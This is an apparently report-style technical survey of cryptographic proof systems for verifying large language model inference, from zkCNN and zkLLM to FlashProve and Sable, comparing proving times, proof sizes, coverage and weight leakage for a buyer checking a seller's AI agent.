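Polynomials directly describe additions and multiplications, but not statements such as "this remainder lies between 0 and 7". A lookup argument proves such statements by showing that every number in a secret list appears in a public table. Sable and zkLLM both build on LogUp, which turns this check into a sum of fractions.

Suppose the table contains 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the prover's list is 1, 3, 1. The prover commits to the list and to the number of times each table entry appears in it: 0, 2, 0 and 1. If these counts are correct, then for every *Z*

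1/(*Z* − 1) + 1/(*Z* − 3) + 1/(*Z* − 1) = 2/(*Z* − 1) + 1/(*Z* − 3).

The left side has one fraction for each number in the list, and the right side has one for each table entry, multiplied by its count. The verifier picks a random *Z*. If *Z* = 5, for example, both sides equal 1.

If the prover replaces the last 1 in the list with 4, which isn't in the table, the left side becomes 1¾ at *Z* = 5. A prover that knew *Z* could claim that 1 appears once and 3 appears three times, which also gives 1¾. But it has to commit to the counts before it learns *Z*, and at *Z* = 6 those counts make the right side 6/5, while the left side is 31/30. No set of counts works for every *Z*, because no fraction on the table side has the denominator *Z* − 4. The chance that a false list passes is roughly the number of different values involved divided by |F|.

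Arithmetic modulo a prime can hide lookups from the verifier. Modulo 7, for example, seven copies of the number 4 contribute 7/(*Z* − 4), which is zero, so the verifier can't detect them. A single test must therefore involve fewer lookups than the prime. Solberg's proof for 16,384 tokens makes about 720 billion lookups, more than 300 times Sable's prime, so the prover splits them into 726 groups of at most about a billion (2³⁰) and commits to separate counts for each group. With a prime of about 255 bits, as in zkLLM, no realistic proof comes near this limit.

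For a function such as SiLU, each table row holds an input and its output. The verifier picks a random *β*, and the prover combines each input *x* and output *y* into the single number *x* + *βy*, so a pair with the wrong output almost never matches any row. Sable puts all its fixed tables and number ranges into one table of about 67 million (2²⁶) rows that every layer uses, with a label for each kind of entry.

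Tables can still become too large. If a step divides by *γ*, rounds, and then applies a function to the *B* possible results, a table listing every possible input needs *Bγ* rows. Sun and colleagues instead look up the rounded result in one table and the remainder in another, which needs only *B* + *γ* rows. If *B* and *γ* are both 65,536, that is about 131,000 rows instead of 4.3 billion. Qu and colleagues use a different lookup method, Lasso, which similarly breaks a large, regular table into small ones.

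The prover still has to show that it added billions of fractions correctly. In tlookup, zkLLM's version of the method, the prover computes the fraction for each list entry and each table row and commits to these as well, which adds one committed number for every lookup. One sumcheck then proves that the two totals match and that each fraction, multiplied by its denominator, gives 1. The calculations for different entries don't depend on each other, so a GPU can do them in parallel.

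Sable adds the fractions in pairs, then adds the results in pairs, until only one is left. Each addition uses the rule

*a*/*b* + *c*/*d* = (*ad* + *cb*)/(*bd*),

which contains only multiplications and additions. Starting from the total, the prover uses a sumcheck for each level to reduce it to a claim about the level below, until it reaches the committed list. This layer-by-layer use of sumcheck is known as GKR, after Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum. The prover doesn't have to commit to any of the intermediate fractions, but it does have to answer many more random questions. A proof for 4,096 tokens contains about half a million of them, and most come from these trees.

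### Why attention is different

SiLU fits in a table because its output depends on one number, but each softmax share depends on every score in its row, and no table could list all possible rows. In Sun and colleagues' method, the prover shifts each row of scores *z*₁, *z*₂, … by a constant *ẑ*, chosen so that the values exp(*zⱼ* − *ẑ*) add up to one. Each share then depends only on its own difference, *zⱼ* − *ẑ*. Computing *ẑ* takes a logarithm and a sum of exponentials, which would be hard to prove, so the verifier instead checks that the shares in each row add up to one, within a small tolerance for rounding.

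The differences cover a wide range, so zkLLM splits each one into digits. An exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials. For a scale *s*, for instance,

exp(−2,345*s*) = exp(−2,000*s*) × exp(−345*s*).

Two tables of 1,000 rows can therefore cover a million differences. If any leading digit is above zero, the share is so small that the table returns zero. The last digits barely change the result, so zkLLM treats their factor as one and checks only that they are in range.

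Because of the tolerance, slightly different values of *ẑ*, and therefore slightly different shares, could pass the same check. That may be harmless in most answers, but a buyer who relies on a close decision would want a rule with only one valid result. Sable's rule, which measures every score from the highest one, allows only one. The prover identifies the token with the highest score. The exponential table has no negative inputs, so the lookup would fail for any score higher than the chosen one. The lookups that prove the exponentials therefore also confirm the maximum.

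Both methods need at least one lookup for every pair of tokens in every attention head. Sumcheck can prove the matrix product that produces the scores with little computation, but the exponential is not a low-degree polynomial, so the prover has to account for each score separately. The number of pairs grows with the square of the text's length, so going from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens multiplies the number of pairs by 16 and raises the exponentials' share of all lookups from a fifth to almost half. Four separate texts of 4,096 tokens contain as many tokens as one text of 16,384 but only a quarter of the pairs, and Solberg's prover takes 1.57 times as long for the single text as for the four. A seller that keeps the whole negotiation history in its prompt has to account for those extra pairs each time it proves an answer.

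### Two ways to commit

Each chain of sumchecks ends with claims such as "the extended weight matrix has the value 16 at this point". The prover proves these claims with a polynomial commitment, which lets it fix a long list of numbers in advance and later prove the value of the list's extension at a point the verifier chooses. Sumcheck works with any polynomial commitment scheme, but the choice strongly affects proof size and proving time.

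zkLLM and NanoZK use elliptic curves. A point on such a curve is a pair of numbers satisfying an equation, and there is a rule for adding two points to get a third. To commit to a list *s*₁, *s*₂, …, the prover multiplies each number by its own public point *Gᵢ* and adds the results:

*s*₁*G*₁ + *s*₂*G*₂ + … + *rH*.

The last term, a random multiple of another public point, keeps the commitment from revealing the list. Finding a different list with the same commitment would require solving the discrete logarithm problem, which nobody knows how to do efficiently on an ordinary computer. Hyrax, the commitment scheme used in zkLLM, arranges *D* numbers in a square and makes one point for each row, so the commitment has about √*D* points. The proof of a value grows only with the logarithm of *D*.

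Proofs made this way are short. Sun and colleagues report less than 200 kB for models of up to 13 billion weights, and Wang gives about 83 kB for a model with 12 layers. But the prover must do curve arithmetic on every committed number, and multiplying a point by a number takes a long series of operations on integers hundreds of bits long. Wang notes that a quantum computer could break the discrete logarithm assumption. Hyrax and Wang's scheme need no trusted setup, but some other curve-based schemes do. In a trusted setup, someone generates the public points from a secret number and then destroys the number. Anyone who kept it could forge proofs, so a buyer offered a proof of this kind should ask who ran the setup.

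Sable and FlashProve instead use hashes and an error-correcting code, which adds redundancy to the data. To encode the numbers 3 and 2, for example, the prover can evaluate 3 + 2*x* at four places, which gives 3, 5, 7 and 9. Any other straight line matches these values in at most one place, so changing one of the original numbers changes at least three of the four encoded ones. A verifier who checks a random encoded number will therefore probably notice the change. Sable encodes columns of up to 8.4 million (2²³) numbers this way, doubling their length. The prover then hashes the encoded values, hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a short list remains, which serves as the commitment. To reveal one value, the prover sends it with the few hashes that connect it to the list.

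To prove a polynomial's value at a point, the prover combines the columns and repeatedly blends the resulting entries in pairs, as in the sumcheck, committing to shorter and shorter lists. The verifier opens random positions to check that the lists came from the encoded data and that the prover blended them correctly.

This needs no curve arithmetic, and it lets the prover use a small field, in which each multiplication is fast. The proof is much longer, though, because one random check catches only some forgeries, so the verifier needs many checks. In Solberg's analysis, a cheating prover survives each check with probability up to about 0.72, so its chance of surviving 153 checks is at most about 2⁻⁷³. Sable reduces this chance to 2⁻¹⁰³ by making the prover search for a number with a rare kind of hash before it learns which positions the verifier will open. The search takes about a billion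 (2³⁰) attempts. An honest prover does it once, while a cheating prover has to repeat it for every new set of positions.

For 4,096 tokens, the model and the trace fill about 32,600 columns, and each of the 153 checks opens four values in every column. These roughly 20 million four-byte values take up 80 MB of the 141 MB proof. Using fewer, longer columns would shorten the proof, because its size depends more on the number of columns than on the amount of data in them. Solberg accepts some extra padding for this reason.

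### Shortening a proof by recursion

A 141 MB proof is awkward to attach to every message, but recursion can shorten it. The verifier is an ordinary program that checks a proof by computing hashes and field operations, then accepts or rejects it. The prover runs this program on the long proof and makes a second proof that the program accepted. The buyer receives only the second proof. Checking the long proof takes far less computation than running the model, so the second proof can be shorter, and the prover can repeat the process. The second proof's statement must still include the weight commitment, the prompt and the output, because without them it would show only that the seller has a valid proof of something.

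Hash-based proofs are harder to shorten this way because their verifiers do so much hashing. For 4,096 tokens, Sable's verifier runs the BLAKE3 hash function's basic step 4.2 million times and does 11 million multiplications in the larger field. BLAKE3 rotates and combines the bits of 32-bit words, which don't fit in Sable's 31-bit field. Solberg therefore splits every word into four bytes and uses lookups for the bit operations, which requires 5,344 committed numbers for each basic step. Other recursive systems often use hash functions designed for field arithmetic. Solberg keeps BLAKE3 to avoid depending on the security of a second hash function, although this makes the recursive proof larger.

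Reducing the verifier's work also helps people who never use recursion. The verifier originally needed 17.8 million basic hash steps. Solberg cut this by packing the data into fewer, longer columns, letting openings share hashes, and removing hashes that added no security. These changes also shrank the proof from 377 MB to 141 MB.

Solberg estimates that the first recursive layer would add about a tenth to the computation needed for the main proof. The hashing part of that layer exists, and in tests it took about 6% of the main proving time. The circuits for field arithmetic, the program that would connect all the parts, and the final layer have not been built yet. The final layer would use a code with more redundancy so that fewer checks suffice. Recursion makes the proof quicker to download and check, but it delays the proof because each layer has to wait for the one inside it.

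Solberg plans to hide the seller's weights by adding zero knowledge in the outer layers, since only the prover would see the inner proof. This would also require a hiding commitment to the weights and a one-time proof that they lie within the allowed range.

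## From convolutional networks to the first language models: zkCNN, EZKL, zkLLM and zkGPT

Researchers started with much smaller models. Qu and colleagues trace the field back to proofs for decision trees, which sort an input through a series of simple tests. Next came convolutional networks, which recognize images by sliding small grids of weights across them. In 2021 Liu, Xie and Zhang published zkCNN, which adapted sumcheck to this sliding operation. According to Sun and colleagues, it produced proofs in less than two minutes for networks about the size of VGG-16, an image classifier with 16 layers of weights.

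A proving time for VGG-16 is hard to interpret without the picture size, because the network repeats the same multiplications at every position. A picture of 224 × 224 pixels needs about 49 times as many as one of 32 × 32. The result is also little help in estimating the time for a language model. Sun and colleagues point out that image networks usually apply softmax only once, after the last layer, and that earlier proof systems left it out. A language model applies softmax in every layer, so a proof has to include it. Even so, zkLLM's verifier adapts parts of zkCNN's code, and zkGPT's prover builds on it.

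### Circuit compilers run out of memory

ZKML, which Chen, Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and Kang presented in 2024, extended the circuit approach to GPT-2. Qu and colleagues ran it on a server with a 16-core Intel Xeon processor and 200 GB of memory. Proving took 4,026 seconds (67 minutes), and checking the proof took 12.1 seconds. The proof was 7.8 kB, the smallest in their comparison. Wang also lists 67 minutes for ZKML, but this is a figure reported in earlier work, not a second measurement.

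Sun and colleagues tested zkML, a 2022 forerunner by some of the same researchers, on a machine with 124.5 GB of memory. It ran out of memory on models larger than the biggest version of GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion weights. They then estimated how long it would have taken with enough memory, and their claim that zkLLM is about 50 times faster is based partly on those estimates. They also credit some of the gain to zkLLM's GPU code.

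Wang's 2026 tests of EZKL show the same problem on a smaller machine, with one Xeon processor, 64 GB of memory and no GPU. EZKL took 19.3 seconds and produced a 26 kB proof for a feed-forward block of width 64. For an attention block of width 16, it took 19.5 seconds and the proof was 39.5 kB. Both blocks are much narrower than those in the smallest GPT-2, which has a width of 768.

Wang gives two conflicting accounts of how EZKL performed at larger sizes. A graph shows its proof passing 14 MB at width 512, after which compilation ran out of memory. But in describing the setup, Wang writes that compilation already exceeded 64 GB beyond widths 64 and 16. Since Wang's own system competes with EZKL, a buyer shouldn't rely on the exact size at which EZKL reportedly failed.

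### NanoZK's separate proofs

Wang's NanoZK proves a model layer by layer, using one circuit for each layer's attention block and another for its feed-forward block. Each circuit's proof is 3.2 to 3.7 kB, whatever the model's width. Proof size is no longer a problem, but Wang's measurements for a single attention block show that proving time still is.

| Width | One-time setup | Proving | Checking |
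|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 3.3 s | 0.9 s | 0.013 s |
| 64 | 122.8 s | 22.0 s | 0.365 s |
| 128 | 526.8 s | 92.9 s | 1.747 s |
| 256 | 1,018 s | 184.3 s | 3.396 s |

The setup depends only on the shape of the circuit, so the prover can reuse it for later requests. A complete layer of width 128 took 94.2 seconds to prove, and at width 256 the combined circuit no longer fit in memory.

The feed-forward block took about 6.3 seconds at every width from 64 to 768, or 43 seconds with setup. Wang explains that its circuit always has 131,072 rows and that smaller models leave some of them empty. But at width 768, the block's two weight matrices contain about 4.7 million numbers, so each row would have to hold 36 of them. The timing table also omits the length of the text, so it's hard to tell how much computation the 6.3 seconds cover.

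Wang projects that proving all of GPT-2 would take 68 seconds per layer, or about 14 minutes for the 12 layers in sequence and two minutes on 12 GPUs. The 68 seconds are the sum of 43 measured on a CPU for the feed-forward block and 25 projected on a GPU for attention. Getting 25 seconds from the last row of the table requires assuming a circuit four times as large and a GPU 30 times as fast as the CPU. Wang gives a range of 15 to 30 for the speedup, and says elsewhere that the work grows with the square of the width, which would make it nine times as large at width 768. With a ninefold increase and a speedup of 15, attention alone would take about 110 seconds per layer.

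The verification time in the paper's abstract, 22 milliseconds, also covers only one feed-forward proof, not the whole model. Verifying 12 layers at width 256 took 41 seconds when the proofs were checked one after another. Wang projects that this would take about six minutes at GPT-2's width, or 30 seconds with 12 threads. A buyer with an ordinary laptop would wait longer for this check than for ZKML's.

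### zkLLM reaches 13 billion weights

zkLLM, published in 2024, was a large step up in size. Sun and colleagues tested it on OPT and Llama 2, two families of open models from Meta, using one Nvidia A100 GPU with 40 GB of memory and 12 processor cores. Each run covered a text of 2,048 tokens. The table gives six of their eight models. Perplexity is for C4, a collection of web pages, with the original model's value first.

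| Model | Weight commitment | Proving | Checking | Proof | Memory | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 11.8 s | 73.9 s | 0.34 s | 141 kB | 1.9 GB | 26.56 → 26.65 |
| OPT-1.3B | 127 s | 221 s | 0.90 s | 147 kB | 3.7 GB | 16.07 → 16.12 |
| OPT-6.7B | 654 s | 548 s | 2.08 s | 157 kB | 15.0 GB | 12.71 → 12.73 |
| OPT-13B | 1,270 s | 713 s | 3.71 s | 160 kB | 22.9 GB | 12.06 → 12.07 |
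| Llama-2-7B | 531 s | 620 s | 2.36 s | 183 kB | 15.5 GB | 7.036 → 7.049 |
| Llama-2-13B | 986 s | 803 s | 3.95 s | 188 kB | 23.1 GB | 6.520 → 6.528 |

The headline figure of "under 15 minutes" refers to the 803 seconds for Llama-2-13B and excludes the weight commitment, which took another 16 minutes for that model and 21 minutes for OPT-13B. The extra time hardly matters to a seller who published the commitment months ago, but one who has just retrained its model would need about half an hour to commit to the new weights and produce the first proof. The verifier also needs the commitment, which is 11 MB for Llama-2-13B, far larger than the proof.

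Proving time grew more slowly than model size. OPT-13B has about 100 times as many weights as OPT-125M but took less than ten times as long to prove. Sun and colleagues attribute this to intermediate computations growing less than the number of weights, and to larger matrices using the GPU more fully.

zkLLM loses very little accuracy. Llama-2-13B's perplexity rose by about 0.1%, compared with 1.9% to 8.3% for the models Solberg converted for Sable. The comparison is rough because the models and texts differ, but zkLLM rounds numbers much more finely. It stores weights and activations in units of 1/65,536, which fit easily in its 255-bit field. A seller whose agent faces close decisions might accept a slower proof for that precision.

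The listed times are for 2,048 tokens, and other measurements suggest that proving time doesn't fall in proportion to the length of the text. Qu and colleagues ran zkLLM on GPT-2, also on an A100, and it took 15.8 seconds. OPT-125M, which is about the same size, took 73.9 seconds in the original tests. The matrices in Qu and colleagues' paper have 32 rows, which suggests a text of 32 tokens. If they used the same length for zkLLM, a text 64 times shorter reduced proving time by a factor of less than five. The fixed time needed to process the weights would explain this.

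### A rerun on a cheaper card

Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues provide a partial check on zkLLM's results in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). They propose a faster method that checks only samples of a computation, and they ran zkLLM's public code for Llama-2-7B as a baseline. Proving took 388.3 seconds on a desktop with a consumer graphics card, the Nvidia RTX 3090, and 32 GB of main memory.

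They also list a proof size of 183 kB, which they took from the zkLLM paper, and a verification time of 2.36 seconds. The verification time probably comes from that paper too, since it matches to the hundredth of a second even though the processor is different. Only the proving time is clearly a new measurement.

That time is 37% shorter than the 620 seconds Sun and colleagues reported, even though the A100 is a data-center GPU. Newer code, a faster processor or a shorter text could each explain part of the difference. Anchuri and colleagues don't give a text length for zkLLM's time, but they tested their own method on 64 × 4,096 tensors. Since 4,096 is the width of Llama-2-7B, this suggests a text of 64 tokens. If zkLLM ran on the same text, it took about six seconds per token, compared with 0.3 in the original test. The rerun shows that people outside the original team can produce such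 a proof on a desktop computer within minutes, but not that zkLLM has become faster.

### Proving on ordinary processors

zkPyTorch, one of two systems from 2025 that ran without a GPU, is a compiler for models written in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. Its reported proving time for Llama-3 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion weights, is 150 seconds per token on a single processor core. At that rate, a 100-token reply would take more than four hours on one core. Latency, memory use, proof size and checking time can't be worked out from a rate per token. For latency, if each token has its own proof, the first is ready after two and a half minutes, but if the figure is an average over a long text, there may be nothing to send until the whole proof is finished.

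zkGPT, which Qu and colleagues presented at the USENIX Security conference in August 2025, proves the smallest GPT-2 in 21.8 seconds. The following figures come from the comparison in their paper. zkLLM ran on an A100, and the ZKML and zkGPT rows with 32 threads on the 16-core server.

| System | Proving | Checking | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZKML | 4,026 s | 12.1 s | 7.8 kB |
| zkLLM | 15.8 s | 0.54 s | 126 kB |
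| zkGPT, one thread, before optimization | 319.6 s | 0.46 s | 154 kB |
| zkGPT, 32 threads, before optimization | 52.3 s | 0.46 s | 154 kB |
| zkGPT, 32 threads, optimized | 21.8 s | 0.35 s | 101 kB |

Running on 32 threads made the prover about six times faster, and the optimizations made it another 2.4 times faster. In layer-by-layer sumcheck, threads repeatedly finish a small piece of work and wait for each other. One optimization reduces this waiting by checking many layers in parallel, which is possible because the prover has already committed to the rounded results between layers. This cut one stage of the proof from 20.3 seconds to 5.7. Merging neighboring roundings cut the time for lookups from 22.4 seconds to 12.1, which is still more than half of the total.

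The faster method for matrix products also helped. In a single-threaded test on all of GPT-2's matrix products, it cut the time from 9.8 seconds to 1.5, a factor of 6.5 rather than the estimated ten.

In the paper's abstract, Qu and colleagues claim speedups of 185 times over ZKML and 279 times over a system by Hao and colleagues. The first figure comes from a run on the same server. Hao and colleagues had not released their code, so Qu and colleagues based the second on times added up from the published paper, which came to 6,096 seconds. The system by Hao and colleagues uses a type of interactive proof in which the two sides exchange large amounts of data. A faster system of this type, by Lu and colleagues, took 112.3 seconds for GPT-2, including the transfer of 2.24 GB over a 500-megabit connection. At that speed the transfer alone takes about 36 seconds. Qu and colleagues note that such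 proofs can't be made non-interactive, so a buyer who took part in one could not pass it on to an arbitrator.

Qu and colleagues also argue that zkGPT would probably beat zkLLM on equal hardware, because an A100 can do 312 trillion operations per second and their processor only about 10 trillion. But the A100 figure is for 16-bit matrix multiplication, and zkLLM spends much of its time on elliptic-curve arithmetic, where the GPU's advantage is smaller. zkGPT may well be more efficient, but this comparison doesn't show that it is.

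The 21.8 seconds were apparently for a text of only 32 tokens, and they exclude the commitment to the weights, which the prover makes in advance. The server had 200 GB of memory, but Qu and colleagues don't report how much of it the prover used. They also say that masking polynomials can add zero knowledge, but they don't list the overhead separately. The conversion to 16-bit integers reduced accuracy only slightly, with GPT-2's perplexity on WikiText-2 rising from 29.3 to 29.5.

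For the negotiation, the most serious omission is that zkGPT doesn't prove the step in which the model looks up a list of numbers for each token of the prompt in a table of weights. Its proof starts from these lists, which the verifier receives as public input. With a published model such as GPT-2, anyone can look up the lists and confirm that they match the prompt. But a secret model's table is also secret, so the buyer could check that the seller's model turned certain numbers into a certain result, but not that those numbers stood for "Will you accept 39 euros?" The seller would have to reveal the table or prove the lookup as well.

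### Which results still stand

Later systems have beaten most of these records. ZKML took 67 minutes to prove GPT-2, while zkGPT and zkLLM each took less than half a minute. zkLLM went up to 13 billion weights, but in 2026 Sable proved a model with 32 billion and FlashProve proved a mixture-of-experts model with 400 billion.

Proving has also become faster. zkLLM took 803 seconds for 2,048 tokens of Llama-2-13B, or about 2.6 tokens per second. FlashProve, which also hides the weights, proves about 110 tokens per second on a newer GPU, and it finishes a whole batch of requests in far less time than zkLLM needed for one text. Sable is also faster than zkLLM, but it doesn't hide the weights.

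The older systems still produce smaller proofs. zkLLM's largest proof is 188 kB, about 1/100 the size of FlashProve's for a 1,024-token request and less than 1/700 the size of Sable's for 4,096 tokens. It also takes about four seconds to check, compared with 17 for FlashProve. But the buyer's agent would first have to wait more than 13 minutes for the seller's GPU to generate the proof.

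## Proving models of 30 to 400 billion parameters: FlashProve and Sable

FlashProve and Sable, which both appeared in November 2026, prove much larger models than zkLLM did. FlashProve handles a model with 400 billion parameters and hides its weights, but it accepts only short texts and by default checks a single token of the answer. Sable handles models of about 30 billion parameters and texts up to 16 times as long, and it checks the whole answer, but each proof reveals a little about the model. Only FlashProve suits a seller with a secret model, although Sable proves something closer to what the buyer wants to know.

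### FlashProve on one graphics processor

Anthropic's announcement, *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), lists eight authors from Anthropic, the Swiss university EPFL, MIT and other institutions. One author is also affiliated with StarkWare, which builds hash-based proofs for blockchains. The team tested FlashProve on a version of Llama 4 Maverick that a third party had compressed to 4 bits per weight. By Solberg's count, the model has 400.7 billion parameters and uses 16.15 billion of them for each token, slightly fewer than the 17 billion usually quoted.

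At 4 bits each, the weights take up about 200 GB, far more than the 80 GB on an H100. The prover therefore keeps them in the host computer's memory and sends them to the GPU in layer-sized pieces. This is why it needs an unusual amount of host memory, about 260 GB according to Solberg and about 290 GB according to Help Net Security. The higher figure is the safer one to plan for when buying hardware.

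Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, gives two other reasons for the system's speed. The work per token grows with the number of active parameters rather than all 400 billion, and the prover works on many finished requests at once, much as a model reads all the tokens of a prompt together. The speeds Razzaq takes from FlashProve's performance guide show how much it helps to prove requests together. The table's waiting times for one and 64 requests are calculated from these speeds, at 1,024 tokens per request.

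| Requests proved together | Tokens per second | Wait for the proofs | GPU time per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.41 | 58.8 s | 58.8 s |
| 24 | 111.23 | 221 to 226 s | about 9 s |
| 64 | 123.31 | about 530 s | about 8 s |

The developers flag the last row as unreliable on cards with 80 GB. *Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026), which presents a different way to check rented computation, also gives 58.8 seconds for a single request. At the headline speed of about 110 tokens per second, every customer waits nearly four minutes. A seller who needs one proof quickly waits about a minute but gets less than a sixth of that speed.

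The first two rows also give a rough breakdown of the minute it takes to prove one request. Going from one request to 24 adds about 162 seconds, or seven seconds for each extra request. If the first request also takes seven seconds, the remaining 52 are fixed overhead for any batch. Most of that is probably spent moving and processing the weights. Maverick has 128 experts, and 1,024 tokens are enough to use a large share of them, so the prover has to process much of the model even for one request. If this is right, shortening the prompt would save a few seconds at most, and a seller with one H100 couldn't get the wait much below 50 seconds that way.

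Batching also lowers overhead. Anthropic's factor of 72 compares the GPU time for a batch with the time vLLM needs for the same texts. A lone request takes more than six times as much GPU time as one in a batch of 24, so its overhead against the same vLLM baseline is about 460. The baseline also favors ordinary inference because, according to Ticong, it measures prompt processing, in which a GPU handles many tokens at once. Writing an answer token by token takes more GPU time, so comparing with that would give a lower factor.

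The factor of 72 would make proving impractical for a company that wanted to prove everything it served. A server with eight fully loaded H100s would need 576 more to keep up, or 752 at the heaviest load in the tests. But a seller who wants to prove one refusal needs one GPU for one minute. Most of the uses that Anthropic proposes, as Infobae lists them, allow a longer wait: an evaluator confirming that the model it tested is the one on sale, a company looking for a compromised server, a researcher documenting which model carried out a security analysis, and a regulator that permits only approved models. A proof that arrives four minutes late is still useful for all of these, so large batches are a sensible choice.

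### Sable on models of about 30 billion parameters

Solberg, who works at MoonMath.ai, built Sable to run on a single Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell, a professional graphics card. Proving 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B costs 6.4 cents at public GPU rates, according to the paper's abstract. That implies a rental rate of about $2.50 an hour for the card, which the table applies to the other measurements.

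| Model and text | Proving | Tokens per second | GPU rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s | 44 | 6.4 cents |
| Qwen2.5-32B, four texts of 4,096 tokens | 253 s | 65 | 17.5 cents |
| Qwen2.5-32B, 16,384 tokens | 398 s | 41 | 27.5 cents |
| Qwen3-32B, 4,096 tokens | 121.8 s | 34 | 8.4 cents |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, 4,096 tokens | 84.7 s | 48 | 5.9 cents |

These prices cover only the time the GPU spends proving. A seller who wants a proof within two minutes of any offer has to keep the machine ready all day, which costs about $20 for eight hours at the same rate. FlashProve doesn't seem to have a set price, but if an H100 also rented for $2.50 an hour, a single request would cost about four cents, and a request in a batch of 24 would cost less than one cent. At these prices, the wait is a bigger obstacle than the cost in a negotiation that involves a handful of proofs.

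Across the three models, a proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens with Sable's own serving program.

In the last row of the table, a proof for Qwen3-30B-A3B takes only 8% less time than one for Qwen2.5-32B, even though Qwen3-30B-A3B uses only about a tenth of its weights for each token. With eight experts per token and 4,096 tokens, the text as a whole uses nearly all the experts, and the prover has to process the weights of each one. The model also needs attention scores and rounding steps, which account for much of the prover's work whatever the size of the experts. FlashProve has an advantage with both the weights and the attention scores. It spreads the weights over 24,576 tokens in a full batch, and in its window of 1,024 tokens, each token has on average a quarter as many earlier tokens to score as in a text of 4,096.

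#### Fitting the trace into memory

The main engineering problem for Sable was the size of its trace. For 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B, the trace holds about 83 billion committed numbers of four bytes each, or 330 GB. For 16,384 tokens, it would take up about 2.4 TB. The prover never needs more than 188 GB of host memory, because it holds only one layer's trace at a time and discards it when it moves to the next layer.

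The prover goes through the model twice. On the first pass, it runs the model from the prompt to the output and commits to the numbers in each layer. It can't start proving yet, because the random questions must depend on all the commitments. On the second pass, it works backward from the output, as sumcheck requires, and recomputes each layer's trace as needed. Repeating the inference adds little time, since running the model takes about a fiftieth of the proving time.

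A proof of this size also involves half a million random questions, each a hash of everything before it, so the prover can't compute them in advance. If the GPU had to send its results to the main processor and wait 20 microseconds for each reply, the waiting would add ten seconds. Solberg avoids this by computing the hashes on the GPU. Since most layers have the same shape, Solberg also records the GPU's instructions for one middle layer and replays them for the others, so the main processor doesn't have to issue them again.

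The buyer also has to download and check the proof. Across the three models, Sable's proofs are 111 to 500 MB, and a compiled verifier checks them in 19 to 56 seconds on one processor core. On a connection of 100 megabits per second, the largest would take 40 seconds to download. At that speed, a buyer would wait about two minutes for Sable's proof of 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B, which takes 92.5 seconds to make, 11 to download and 19 to check. The wait would be about 77 seconds for FlashProve's proof of a single 1,024-token request, which takes 58.8 seconds to make, less than two to download and 17 to check with 24 threads.

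### Why Sable's proofs leak the weights

A hash-based proof can hide a secret number by combining it with random ones. Suppose the secret is 3. The prover picks a random number, here 2, and encodes both as the line 3 + 2*x*. A verifier who opens the encoded value at *x* = 1 sees 5 but can't work out the secret, because a secret of 4 with a random number of 1 would also give 5, and every other secret has a matching random number too. If the verifier also opens the value at *x* = 2 and sees 7, only one line fits both points, and the secret has to be 3. The prover therefore needs one random number for each opening, or a thousand random numbers to protect the secret against a thousand openings.

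Sable adds no random numbers to the weights. Each value the verifier opens therefore gives an equation that the weights in that column must satisfy, and an observer who collects as many different equations as the column has weights can solve for them. The verifier opens the same positions in every column, so all the model's weights become readable at about the same time, after roughly 19,000 proofs.

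Ordinary algebra recovers the weights from 19,000 proofs, which one GPU proving texts of 4,096 tokens around the clock would produce in 20 days. An attacker who also uses the fact that each weight is a small integer might need fewer. A buyer who received a hundred proofs during a negotiation would hold less than 0.4% of the encoded values, far too few to solve the equations. But proofs are easy to copy, and buyers who dealt with the same seller could pool theirs.

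Sable doesn't use a hiding commitment either, so a buyer could recompute the commitment from published weights and find out if the seller's "secret" model was an unmodified open one. Solberg therefore describes the current system as a tool for open-weight models and for auditors.

FlashProve hides the weights, which probably explains why one commitment can serve only a limited number of batches, at most 688,127 according to Solberg. Each batch presumably uses up some of the random numbers that protect the weights, and when they run out the provider has to repeat the 39-minute preparation. At 24 requests per batch, the limit is 16.5 million requests, which matches the 16 million that Anthropic advertises. A provider that proves requests one at a time gets only 688,127, but one GPU would need more than 15 months to produce that many proofs.

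Replacing the commitment complicates matters for a buyer who relies on an evaluator's report. A hiding commitment reveals nothing about the weights, so a new commitment to the same weights looks unrelated to the old one. The evaluator would have to confirm the new commitment too, or the seller would have to prove that both contain the same model. Sable avoids this problem because its commitment never expires.

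### What each proof covers

The buyer also has to ask what a valid proof says about the reply. The table compares the two systems on this point.

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens checked for an exact match | One per request by default | Every token of the reply |
| Rule for ending the reply | No | Yes |
| Random sampling | No | Yes, with a seed fixed in advance |
| Longest text in the tests | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
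| Models | Mixture of experts only | Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, with or without experts |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

FlashProve's default proof covers a window of up to 1,024 tokens and the one token after it. It shows that the integer version of the committed model gives that next token the highest score, but not that the model wrote any of the text in the window. For example, if the window contains the prompt and the words "We cannot accept 39", and the next token is "euros", the proof shows that the model scores "euros" highest, but not that it wrote "cannot".

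According to Ticong, the developers found no measurable difference in speed when they checked every token of a reply under the looser policy, but that policy doesn't replace an exact check. A seller who wanted an exact check of every token under the default policy could make a separate request for each token, with each window one token longer than the last. A reply of 24 tokens would fill one batch and take about 221 seconds to prove, and the buyer would receive 24 proofs totaling 450 MB. A single proof takes 21 seconds to check on one thread and 17 seconds on 24 threads, so a computer with enough memory could run one check per thread and finish all 24 in not much more than 21 seconds.

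A simpler option would be to ask the model a question it can answer with one token, such as whether it accepts 39 euros, yes or no. The window then holds only the prompt, which the buyer knows, and the exact check covers the entire answer. But the question and any earlier messages have to fit into 1,024 tokens, roughly 750 English words. A supply contract with its delivery terms would exceed that limit before the agents had exchanged an offer.

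Sable's proof covers the whole reply, including any random sampling. FlashProve covers only deterministic output, in which the model always picks the highest-scoring token. This leaves the provider no random seed to manipulate, but most providers use random sampling in their chatbots, and FlashProve can't confirm that a provider followed its own sampling rule.

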